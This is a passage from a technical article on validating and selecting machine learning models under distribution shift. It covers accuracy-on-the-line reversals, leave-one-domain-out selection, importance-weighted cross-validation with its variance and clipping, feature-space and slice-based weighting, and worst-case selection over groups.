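If a is positive and every candidate lies exactly on the line, the best source model is also the best target model, however much accuracy they all lose. The fit was often very good. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in transformed accuracy on a rebuilt test set. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing the settings, the training time or the amount of training data moved models only along the line. Agreement between pairs of models often follows a similar line, so one can estimate target accuracy without labels.

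As with the ImageNet rankings, the line is less useful for choosing between shortlisted models with similar scores. Different kinds of model can also follow different lines. When Miller and colleagues tested models on images from wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A developer comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch therefore can't assume that the one with the higher source score will do better on the target.

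### When the correlation weakens or reverses

On some shifts, source accuracy provides almost no information about target accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital, where the staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs per model did not remove this variation.

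The correlation can become negative when models learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the source data but not in deployment. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, which may learn to call any animal on grass a cow. Candidates that rely more on the background may score higher on source photographs and lower on photographs of cows on beaches. Choosing the highest source score would then select the model that depends most on the shortcut.

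Wrong labels in the training data can produce such a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region helped to predict the label. When they added label noise with probability 0.5, source and target accuracy were negatively correlated among networks that fitted every training example, including those with wrong labels. The correlation was positive with correct labels, and weaker but still positive among networks that did not fit every noisy label, for instance because training stopped early. In these experiments, the reversal required both the regional shortcut and memorised label errors.

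This happens because a model cannot fit a wrong label using the features that determine the correct one, so it has to use irrelevant features. Relying on many of these may do little harm on the source distribution, but a shift can move many of them in an unfavourable direction at once. For example, suppose a linear classifier assigns inputs with scores above zero to the positive class and gives each of 20 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1. If each of these features is one unit lower in deployment, the score falls by 2, and every input that would have scored between 0 and 2 changes class.

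Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Suppose no positive score exceeds C on the source distribution. After the shift, an input with a positive score becomes negative with probability at least

1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)),

where m is the number of irrelevant features the model uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest absolute weights on them, γ is the average movement against those weights, and σ measures how much the movement varies. The bound requires mτγ to be larger than C. With weights of 0.1, γ = 1, σ = 1 and C = 1, the probability is at least 92% for 20 irrelevant features and above 99.99% for 40. More data does not solve the problem, because a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

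Such reversals may be more common than benchmark averages suggest. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks show accuracy on the line because they do not include harmful changes in shortcuts. If so, they can't show which models would withstand such changes.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked within the target data of existing benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, searched for the group with the most negative correlation between the two accuracies, and checked that correlation on models not used in the search. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the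 correlation was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them. The overall correlation can still be positive if accuracy on the other 23% rises steeply enough with source accuracy to outweigh the decline on the subset. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

The subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of the target data for a dataset of toxic online comments, a quarter for wildlife cameras and 6% for sketches of objects. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was weak on the examples that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversals. But Salaudeen and colleagues used target labels to search for the negatively correlated subsets, and a real deployment may not consist mainly of such examples. The results show that a change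 in the mix of target inputs could reverse a ranking of models, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

A developer with several source domains can check for this kind of reversal before choosing a model. For each configuration, the developer trains on all the domains but one, then scores the model on both the familiar domains and the held-out one. If configurations with higher familiar scores do no better on the held-out domain, pooled validation is a doubtful basis for the choice. If they do better, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because a shortcut that works in every source domain may still fail in deployment.

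### A combined rule tested on 14 new domains

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a rule that uses pooled validation to remove weak configurations and leave-one-domain-out validation to choose among the rest.

An earlier experiment in the same paper had shown no clear gain from held-out-domain validation. It scored each configuration by the mean of its average and lowest held-out-domain accuracies. Compared with pooled validation under the same search method, this score changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on images in different artistic styles (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points on product reviews (−0.65 to −0.05), even though the latter used three training runs per configuration where pooled validation used one.

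For the main study, Zaveri generated 64 configurations per task and used two image datasets with eight target domains to develop a new rule. The rule has four steps:

1. Train every configuration on all the source domains with three random seeds, and keep the 16 with the highest average pooled score.
2. For each of these 16, leave out each source domain in turn, again with three seeds, and measure accuracy on the domain left out.
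3. For each seed, subtract the standard deviation of these accuracies from their mean, and average the results over the seeds.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest result and retrain it on all the source data.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean favours consistent configurations. A configuration that scores 80% on each of three held-out domains has an adjusted score of 80%, while one that scores 90%, 85% and 74% has a higher mean, 83%, but an adjusted score of only 76.3%.

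Zaveri fixed the rule before training or testing any model on the two datasets kept for the final test. One contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and the other computer-generated images of the back seats of ten car models. For each of these 14 target domains, Zaveri retrained the rule's choice and the pooled-validation choice with five seeds and compared their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

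| Target domain | Pooled validation | Combined rule | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera location 100 | 30.8% | 30.1% | −0.66 |
| Camera location 38 | 20.4% | 23.2% | +2.73 |
| Camera location 43 | 23.0% | 23.1% | +0.09 |
| Camera location 46 | 22.0% | 21.6% | −0.38 |
| Car: A-Class | 99.0% | 98.7% | −0.26 |
| Car: Escape | 98.6% | 98.0% | −0.65 |
| Car: Hilux | 96.9% | 97.0% | +0.15 |
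| Car: i3 | 85.9% | 85.8% | −0.13 |
| Car: Lexus | 98.2% | 98.1% | −0.07 |
| Car: Tesla | 97.4% | 96.8% | −0.63 |
| Car: Tiguan | 84.3% | 85.3% | +1.03 |
| Car: Tucson | 95.2% | 97.8% | +2.55 |
| Car: X5 | 93.7% | 89.4% | −4.27 |
| Car: Zoe | 95.5% | 95.3% | −0.23 |

The combined rule did better on five domains and worse on nine. Its average effect was +0.444 points on the wildlife cameras and −0.251 on the cars. Zaveri had planned to weight the two datasets equally, which gives an overall gain of 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. Weighting all 14 domains equally instead gives a loss of 0.05 points.

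The study found no reliable gain, but it did not show that the two procedures are equally good, because the interval runs from an average loss of about 0.7 points to an average gain of nearly one. The result also may not apply to other ways of using held-out domains for selection, since the study tested only one rule on two image datasets. It used a small pretrained network, kept most of it fixed, and trained for only 200 steps per run. A larger network with longer training might give different results.

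The results are still a strong reason not to assume that a validation procedure works because it resembles deployment. In all 14 cases the rule's choice had a better held-out-domain score than the pooled choice, yet it did better on the target in only five. The held-out-domain scores also took 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 for pooled validation, which nearly tripled the total. Random variation between runs was large enough that in 11 of the 14 domains, the choice that did better with one seed did worse with another. A developer who trained each choice only once could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

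Cutting the rule's shortlist from 16 configurations to eight did not improve its average result. The idea came after these results, in which the rule won five times and lost three when it chose a configuration ranked second to eighth by pooled validation, but lost all six times when it chose one ranked ninth to sixteenth. In a later comparison over all four datasets, the shortlist of eight did worse than pooled validation by 0.37 points on average and the original shortlist of 16 did better by 0.09, though both intervals included zero. Zaveri compared nine alternatives to pooled validation in this way, and none met the criteria set for further testing.

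The eight development tasks help explain why pooled validation is hard to beat. Zaveri had measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations on these tasks, so their regret was known. On average, the pooled choice was 0.94 points below the best configuration, while the configuration with the highest mean held-out-domain accuracy was 2.06 points below it. The gap between the best and the median configuration ranged from 2.8 to 9.5 points, so pooled validation captured much of the available gain. Leave-one-domain-out scores ranked the full set of configurations better on one of the two datasets, with a rank correlation with target accuracy of 0.98 against 0.94 for pooled validation. They ranked it worse on the other, at 0.67 against 0.81, and a developer without target data would not know which case applied.

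### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Selection takes the least compute when the candidates are checkpoints, copies of the model saved during a single training run. The usual rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy, but several are often almost equally accurate. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep all checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best accuracy and choose the one whose predicted probabilities are most reliable on the source validation data. Their measure of reliability combines the probability given to the correct label with how closely the model's confidence matches its actual accuracy.

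Across 360 runs on two datasets, this rule changed average target accuracy by +0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The improvement in predicted probabilities was also small, but clearer, with the standard loss falling by about 1%. The rule may therefore suit a developer who uses the model's confidence, for instance to decide which cases to send to a person. It is not a safe way to raise accuracy, because across 540 runs, including those used to develop the rule, it lowered target accuracy in 118, by at least one point in 76 of them.

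The accuracy limit is essential. When Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by calibration error alone on a dataset of household objects, they selected the checkpoint from before training began in about 95% of runs, and average target accuracy was about 2%. A model that guesses at random can be well calibrated if its confidence is very low.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on source data can choose the most accurate checkpoint for every possible target. As with unlabelled inputs, the checkpoints can rank in opposite orders on two targets while the developer's data stay the same, so source-only selection requires some assumption about the shift.

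One useful assumption is that deployment inputs fall within the range of the source data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested how much this matters on seven engineering datasets. They tuned methods that predict a range for an outcome, such as the strength of concrete, using only source data. They then measured whether improvements on source validation data carried over to three kinds of test:

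| Test data | Correlation between source and test improvement | Tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the source | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Shifted, but overlapping the source | 0.40 | 58% of cases |
| Beyond the source range or in a new operating regime | 0.04 | 49% of cases |

Tuning on source data therefore helped under a moderate shift but was no better than chance under a severe one. The average combines large improvements and large losses. Some of the methods have a setting called a kernel, which controls how predictions behave away from the training data. For one such method, the kernels chosen on source data made the score 419% worse on a ship-engine dataset and 60% better on a building-heating dataset. Source validation could not predict either result because it included no inputs from the region where the kernel mattered most.

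Even without deployment data, a developer often knows whether the model will receive inputs outside the source range, such as concrete older than any tested sample or weather hotter than any recorded day. If so, a few new measurements from outside that range are likely to be more useful than another round of tuning. The same applies to a safety classifier whose domains are datasets of prompts, since leaving out one dataset at a time only tests kinds of prompt the developer has already collected.

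## Reweighting validation data to resemble deployment

A sample of unlabelled deployment inputs shows which kinds of input are more common in use than in the validation set. The developer can then count validation errors on those inputs more heavily. For example, if tax questions make up 2% of the validation set and 10% of real traffic, each error on a tax question counts five times. The weighted error estimates each candidate's deployment error without new labels.

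### The identity and its two conditions

The importance weight of an input x is the number of times more common it is in deployment than in the source data:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

To see why weighting works, write a candidate's expected loss in deployment as a sum over inputs and labels:

E_target[loss] = Σ p_target(x) p_target(y|x) loss(f(x), y).

Under covariate shift, p_target(y|x) equals p_source(y|x). Making that substitution, then multiplying and dividing by p_source(x), gives

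E_target[loss] = Σ p_source(x) w(x) p_source(y|x) loss(f(x), y) = E_source[w(x) loss].

The average weighted loss on source data therefore estimates the deployment risk without any deployment labels.

The first condition is covariate shift, and the developer can't tell from the weights when it fails. In the earlier spam example, a message with a link gets a weight of 0.74/0.50 = 1.48, and one without gets 0.52. The filter that flags everything then has an estimated error of about 36%, even if the cause is label shift and the filter's true error is 10%. Label shift needs different weights, p_target(y)/p_source(y), which the developer can compute only after estimating how common each class is in deployment.

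The second condition is that the source covers everything the target contains. If some deployment inputs never occur in the source data, such as a new kind of attack on a safety classifier, the weighted average leaves them out. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) call this support shift in *Mandoline* and show that it can also arise from an irrelevant difference between source and target. Suppose all source photographs come from one camera and all deployment photographs from another, and the camera has no effect on a model's errors. If the inputs record the camera, every source photograph gets a weight of zero, so every model's estimated error is zero.

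### Importance-weighted cross-validation

In 2000, Shimodaira showed that weighting the training losses in this way leads, with enough data, to the best model for the target within the chosen class. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the weights to validation. The developer:

1. estimates the weight of every labelled source example;
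2. divides the source data into several parts, for instance ten;
3. leaves out each part in turn, trains every configuration on the rest, and multiplies the loss on each left-out example by its weight;
4. averages the weighted losses for each configuration;
5. chooses the configuration with the lowest average and retrains it on all the source data.

For models that are already trained, the developer only has to weight each model's losses on the ordinary validation set.

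Sugiyama and colleagues prove that the estimate is almost unbiased if the weights are exact. When each part is a single example, the estimate's expected value equals the target risk of a model trained on one fewer example. The proof holds for any loss function, type of model and training method.

In one experiment, the candidates were straight lines fitted to 150 noisy points on a curve. The training inputs were centred on 1 and the test inputs on 2, and the candidates differed in how much weight their training gave to points near the test region. Over 1,000 repetitions, the lines selected by ordinary cross-validation had an average test error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for weighted cross-validation and a best possible 0.069.

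The gains on real data were smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues also tested weighted cross-validation on 14 datasets of brain signals from five people, with training and test data from different recording sessions. It led to a lower error than ordinary cross-validation on three datasets, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and to the same error on the other 11. They warn that an unbiased estimate does not guarantee a good choice, because it can still vary widely from sample to sample.

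### Estimating the weights

The developer does not know the two input distributions and has to estimate their ratio from samples. One approach is to fit a distribution to each sample and divide one by the other, as the brain-signal study did with normal distributions in two to six dimensions. This tends to work badly for images and text, where densities are hard to estimate. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) calls this the naive approach and instead estimates the ratio directly.

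A simple direct method uses a classifier. The developer mixes source inputs with deployment inputs and trains a classifier to output c(x), the probability that input x came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (n_source / n_target) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)),

where n_source and n_target are the numbers of inputs used for training. With 10,000 source inputs and 2,000 deployment inputs, an input for which c(x) is 0.5 gets a weight of 5. The developer should train this classifier on different source examples from those it will weight. Otherwise it may memorise that they came from the source and give them weights near zero.

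The classifier also has to be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.90 gives a weight of 9 and a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99. An overconfident classifier can therefore rank the inputs correctly and still give some of them weights many times too large. Checking its probabilities on held-out inputs from both sources, and recalibrating them if necessary, reduces this problem. Probabilities near 1 matter most, but they are the hardest to check because few source examples have them.

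Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe the main alternatives:

- Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the source sample's averages match the target's, across a very large set of functions of the input.
- KLIEP, the method of the 2007 paper on direct estimation, makes the reweighted source distribution as close as possible to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.
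- Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error of the estimated ratio.
- Telescoping estimation builds a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target and multiplies the ratios of neighbouring ones.

The last method is meant for distributions that are far apart, where estimates of the ratio become much less accurate.

The methods can give very different results on the same data. Chen and colleagues tested a model that classifies faces on a set in which 30% of the photographs were blurry, compared with 1% in the validation set. Unweighted validation accuracy differed from test accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average. Using a classifier to weight the validation data reduced the difference to 0.5 points, but kernel mean matching and a version of least-squares fitting did not reduce it.

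### A worked example with two models

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled validation items, 900 from domain X and 100 from domain Y, and deployment will be half X and half Y. Each item from X gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each item from Y a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The candidates are model P and model Q (these letters now name models, not distributions):

| Candidate | Error on X | Error on Y | Unweighted error | Weighted error |
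|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 4% | 20% | **5.6%** | 12.0% |
| Model Q | 7% | 10% | 7.3% | **8.5%** |

Weighting changes the choice from P to Q. It is also less precise than the table suggests, because half of each weighted error depends on only 100 items. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / 2,778 = 360.

The weighted sample is therefore about as informative as 360 equally weighted items. If only 1% of the validation items came from Y, each of those ten items would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40.

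Ten items are too few to choose reliably between P and Q. On average, P makes two errors on them and Q makes one. If the two models' errors are independent, there is about a 38% chance that P makes no more errors than Q. When that happens, weighted validation selects P, although Q is much better in deployment. With 100 items from Y, the chance of a wrong choice is about 8%.

### Variance and skew

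Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, give the variance of the weighted estimate for n examples as

(1/n) × (E_target[w(x) loss²] − R²),

where R is the true target risk. The variance for n labelled deployment examples has the same formula without w(x), so weighting adds most uncertainty when a model's errors fall on inputs with large weights. In the worked example, model P's weighted error has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled deployment items it would be 1.0. For this model, the validation set is therefore worth only about 210 deployment items. The effective sample size of 360 is too optimistic here because it depends only on the weights, and most of P's weighted errors are in Y.

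The loss of precision grows with the distance between the two distributions. The relevant measure is a form of the Rényi divergence,

d₂ = Σ p_target(x)² / p_source(x),

which equals 1 when the distributions are identical. In the example it is 2.78, and dividing 1,000 by 2.78 gives the effective sample size of 360. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use a bound from earlier work by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri. In its simplest form, for losses between 0 and 1, the bound says that the variance is at most (d₂ − R²)/n.

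The divergence can be infinite even when the source covers every possible target input. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, consider a target that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a normal source with mean −1. If the source's standard deviation is also 1, d₂ is about 2.7, and 1,000 source examples have an effective sample size of about 370. If it is 0.7 or less, the variance of the weights is infinite. The effective sample size computed from any one dataset is still finite, and can look acceptable if the dataset contains no inputs with enormous weights.

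Reweighting can also mislead when the validation sample is small. Suppose the developer in the worked example draws only 100 validation items, each with a 1% chance of coming from Y. In about 82% of such samples, model P makes no error on an item from Y, and its weighted error averages about 2%. In the other 18%, it makes at least one such error, whose weight of 50 raises the estimate above 50%. The estimate is unbiased because its average over all samples is the correct 12%, but most samples give a figure that is far too low.

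Kouw and Loog tested how such skewed estimates affect selection. They drew 10,000 datasets of each size from a source somewhat narrower than the target, and used weighted validation to choose a regularisation setting, which adjusts how a model fits its data. With two examples per dataset, underestimates of the risk were about twice as common as overestimates, and both led to poor settings. With 32 examples, the difference had almost disappeared. But the inputs had only one dimension and the shift was mild. They expect higher-dimensional problems to need more data. If the source is wider than the target, most datasets overestimate the risk instead.

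### Clipping and softened weights

Many developers clip very large weights, lowering every weight above some limit to that limit. This reduces the variance but adds bias, because the heaviest inputs then count for less than their true share of deployment. In the worked example, with a limit of 3, Y counts as 37.5% of deployment instead of 50%.

Kimura and Hino describe two smoother versions. Shimodaira's version raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other replaces the source density in the denominator with a mixture of the source and target densities, giving a weight of w / (1 − λ + λw), which cannot exceed 1/λ. The table shows each method applied to the worked example, with λ = 0.5 for both smoother versions. Every estimate is self-normalised, meaning it is divided by the total weight.

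| Weights | Implied share of Y | Model P | Model Q | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 12.0% | **8.5%** | 360 |
| Clipped at 3 | 37.5% | 10.0% | **8.1%** | 543 |
| Square root | 25% | 8.0% | **7.8%** | 800 |
| Mixture in the denominator | 21% | **7.3%** | 7.6% | 889 |
| None | 10% | **5.6%** | 7.3% | 1,000 |

The effective sample size rises as the implied mix moves back towards the source data. The mixture weights have a high effective sample size of 889 but select the wrong model, because the break-even share of Y is about 23%. Clipping at any limit below 1.5 would also select the wrong model. A limit on the weights is therefore a hidden assumption about deployment, and a developer who clips should check whether the choice of model changes with the limit.

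Softened weights are easier to justify in training than in validation, because a more stable model may be worth a little bias. In their 2007 experiments, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller trained candidate models with different values of λ, the exponent that softens the weights, but used the full weights to choose among them.

### Correcting the estimate with a control variate

A control variate reduces variance without limiting the weights. It relies on the fact that the true weights average exactly 1 over the source distribution. If their average in a particular sample is above 1, the sample contains too many heavily weighted items, and the estimated risk is probably too high. Kouw and colleagues subtract a correction in proportion to the excess:

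corrected risk = average of [w(x) loss − β(w(x) − 1)],

where β is the covariance of the weighted loss and the weight, divided by the variance of the weight. With the best β, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted loss and the weight.

For model P in the worked example, β is 0.22. Suppose the validation sample happens to contain 120 items from Y instead of 100, and P's error rates on X and Y are unchanged. The weights then average 1.089 and the uncorrected estimate is 14.0%. The correction subtracts 0.22 × 0.089, or 2.0 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 12.0%. In practice the developer has to estimate β from the same data, which adds a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

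Kouw and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data and on weather measurements used to predict high-ozone days, with 100,000 small datasets for each. On the simulated data it made almost no difference on average. But in the tenth of datasets with the most variable weights, ordinary weighting led to much worse settings, and the corrected version did not. The correction adds little work because the weights are already available, but it can't make up for inputs missing from the sample.

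### Weighting in a learned feature space

Raw images from two domains may hardly overlap, even when the differences have little to do with the labels. Domain adaptation methods address this by training a network on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs together, so that its internal features look similar for both. Deep Embedded Validation, the method of You and colleagues, computes the weights from these features instead of the raw inputs. For each candidate, it:

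1. computes the candidate's features for the source training data, the source validation data and the target inputs;
2. trains a small classifier to distinguish the source training features from the target features;
3. turns the classifier's probabilities into weights for the validation examples;
4. averages the weighted losses and applies the control variate.

You and colleagues tested it on two image benchmarks. In VisDA, the source consists of computer-rendered images and the target of real photographs. Office-31 contains pictures of office objects from an online shop and two kinds of camera. The table gives the target accuracy of the selected models:

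| Selection rule | VisDA | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Importance-weighted validation | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| Target labels (oracle) | 72.6% | 88.2% |

On VisDA, ordinary weighting led to a much worse model choice than no weighting. You et al. attribute this to the features it used, which came from a general pretrained network and still differed greatly between rendered images and photographs, making the weights unstable. Deep Embedded Validation without the control variate reached 70.2%, so most of the method's advantage came from the learned features.

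When the weights are computed from features instead of inputs, the identity also requires examples with the same features to have the same expected loss in both domains. This is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because adaptation can break it. If a network gives rendered trucks and photographed buses the same features, the two domains overlap well, but the source labels are wrong for the target. Each candidate also has its own features and therefore its own weights, so an error in one candidate's weights can change the ranking. With weights computed from the inputs, all candidates share the same weights and such errors partly cancel.

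### Weighting by slices that people define

Someone who knows the application can often say which differences between the source and deployment data matter. In Mandoline, a method by Chen and colleagues, the developer writes yes-or-no tests, such as whether a photograph is blurry or a review contains the word "not". The method compares how often each combination of answers occurs in the source and deployment data, and weights the source examples accordingly. Differences that no test covers, such as the type of camera, do not affect the weights. The developer can also state how reliable each test is, and the method adjusts for mistakes.

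On the blurry faces, Mandoline's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.16 percentage points when it used one test for blur, compared with about 0.5 for classifier weights. Classifier weights did better on toxic comments that mention different social groups, where they were off by 0.03 points and Mandoline by 0.12. Replacing the dataset's own group labels with rough keyword searches did not make Mandoline's estimates worse.

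A harder experiment used eight language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The source sentences came from a single genre and the target sentences from many. The tests recorded each model's predictions and their uncertainty. Mandoline's accuracy estimates were off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 5.5 for classifier weights and 6.2 for unweighted accuracy. Its largest error was 5.9 points, compared with 17.9 and 15.6. It also ranked the models well overall, with a Kendall correlation of 0.786, or three of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. All three mistakes were among the top three models, the ones a developer would be choosing between, but a wrong choice would have made little difference because their accuracies were within about one point of one another.

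The result depends on whether the tests capture the shift. In another experiment, the target contained sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. With only a test for shared words, Mandoline's accuracy estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding tests for negative answers, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding classifier weights as another slice reduced it to 0.6. The source data included 1% of the target examples, with their labels, because it otherwise had almost no suitable examples to weight. Without target labels, a developer also could not have measured how much each added test helped.

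### Tests on engineering simulations

In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) tested these selection rules on networks that predict the results of engineering simulations. Their 1,508 training runs covered hot rolling of metal, sheet-metal forming, electric motors and heat sinks. In each task, the source and target used separate ranges of an important design parameter, such as the thickness of a metal slab. The source therefore did not cover the target, so the tasks violated the second condition for weighting by design.

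The next table gives the target error on hot rolling for GraphSAGE, a type of network, with four adaptation methods. Each selection rule was used to choose how strongly to apply the adaptation, and the figures are averages over four random seeds. Without adaptation, the error was 0.262.

| Adaptation method | Source error | Importance-weighted validation | Deep Embedded Validation | Target labels (oracle) |
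|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 0.555 | 0.509 | 0.885 | 0.195 |
| CMD | 1.031 | 0.294 | 1.934 | 0.209 |
| DARE-GRAM | 0.304 | 0.224 | 1.189 | 0.209 |
| Deep CORAL | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.214 | 0.197 |

Deep Embedded Validation, which had nearly matched the oracle on images, led to the worst choice with all four methods. With DANN, the models chosen by each of the three practical rules had, on average, at least 1.9 times the error of the unadapted network, although a good choice would have had a quarter less error than that network. A few very bad runs raised some of these averages. For DANN, the standard deviation across seeds was larger than the average error for two of the three rules.

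In this table, ordinary weighting beat source error with three of the four methods. But with a different network, PointNet, on the same task, source error did better with three of the four. Across the benchmark's 13 combinations of task and network, the best result without target labels came from source error in six, importance weighting in four and Deep Embedded Validation in three. Setinek and colleagues conclude that no selection rule was consistently best. These results show that the weighting methods still return weights and choose a model when the distributions don't overlap, but they aren't evidence against weighting when the distributions do overlap.

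### When source labels are missing too

Weighting becomes harder when earlier decisions have left some source examples without labels, as in the hospital records that Ulichney and Coston used. If doctors test older patients less often, weighting the labelled patients by the ordinary density ratio does not fully correct for their absence. Each labelled example needs a second factor:

weight = [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] × [1 / π(x)],

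where π(x) is the probability that a source patient with characteristics x has a label. If a kind of patient is four times as common at the new hospital and only a fifth of such patients had the test, each labelled one gets a weight of 20. In addition to the usual two conditions, this requires every kind of patient to have some chance of a label, and the recorded characteristics to account for any link between testing and the outcome.

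Multiplying two estimated ratios can make the result very unstable, so Ulichney and Coston add a model that predicts the candidate's loss from the inputs. They average its predictions over the unlabelled target patients, then use the weighted source labels to correct its mistakes. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the loss model and in the weights, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

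To test this, Ulichney and Coston combined real patient characteristics with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error. They made older patients both more likely to have the condition and less likely to have a label. At the three hospitals with different patients, their method had the least bias. Correcting only for the difference between hospitals overestimated the error at all three, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more on age. Simply multiplying the two weights also gave biased estimates. The results for total error were less clear, since correcting only for the difference between hospitals did about as well as the full method at one hospital, and correcting only for missing labels did about as well at another.

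Other simulations violated each assumption in turn. The method still worked fairly well with rare labels and large density ratios. But when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, or an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and the outcome, the bias of every method grew with the size of the violation.

### Signs that the weights cannot be trusted

The developer should first check how well the domain classifier separates held-out source inputs from deployment inputs. If it is almost always right, the two sets hardly overlap in the features it uses, and few source examples are informative about deployment. The deployment inputs it identifies most confidently are worth reading. Some may differ from source inputs only in format, which the developer can remove from the features. Others may be of a kind that the source data lacks, and no weighting can make up for that.

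The average weight should be close to 1 before self-normalising. In the sample of 100 items described above, the average is 0.51 if no item comes from Y. An average far from 1 can mean that the sample missed the heavily weighted inputs, that the classifier is badly calibrated, or that the source does not cover the target. Self-normalised weights always average 1, so their average can't reveal any of these problems.

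A low effective sample size is another warning, but a high one does not prove that the weighted errors are precise, as model P shows. A more direct check is to resample the validation data many times, recompute the weighted errors each time and count how often each candidate has the lowest error. The developer can also remove the ten examples with the largest weights and repeat the selection. If a different model is selected, someone should check their labels, because a single wrong label with a weight of 50 can reverse the choice.

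The weighted validation data should also resemble deployment data on features that were not used directly to estimate the weights. If the weighted validation messages average 40 words and deployment messages average 90, the weights don't correct for all of the shift. Different methods of estimating the weights, such as using a classifier or a set of slices, should also lead to the same choice of model.

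If the source data contains several domains, the developer can test the procedure by holding one out, weighting the others to resemble it, and comparing each candidate's estimated error with its true error on the held-out domain. If weighted validation does no better than unweighted validation in these trials, the developer has little reason to rely on weighting for the real target.

None of these checks uses labels from the real target, so weights can pass all of them and still give the wrong answer, as they would in the spam example under label shift.

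## Choosing for the worst plausible distribution

Importance weighting aims at a single deployment distribution and needs a sample of inputs from it. A developer without such a sample can instead describe a range of distributions that deployment might follow, and choose the candidate that does best in the worst case. The range is the uncertainty set, U, and the rule is to

minimise over f: the largest R_Q(f), over all Q in U.

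In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace this approach to statistics, operations research and control theory. The minimax rule in the customer-message example is the case where U contains every mix of the three domains.

Most research on the subject concerns robust training, which adjusts a model's parameters to lower its worst-case loss. Robust selection only compares the worst-case scores of existing models, so it also works for models trained in the ordinary way. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained ordinary classifiers on about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, normal or spam. Choosing the settings and stopping point by validation accuracy on the worst group of users, instead of ignoring the groups, raised worst-group accuracy from 19.6% to 34.1% and lowered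 average accuracy from 81.6% to 78.8%.

### Three kinds of uncertainty set

The simplest set contains all mixtures of the known domains. Papers usually call these domains groups and often define them by both class and attribute, such as men with blond hair. Expected error is highest at a corner of the set of permitted weights, and each corner of this set puts all the weight on one group. Protecting against every mixture therefore means choosing the candidate with the lowest worst-group error, as Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert note in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026).

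This set assumes that each group looks the same in deployment as in the source data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested cases where that assumption fails. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used for recognising blond hair, the worst-group accuracy of one earlier method dropped by about 34.7% when the distribution within a minority group changed.

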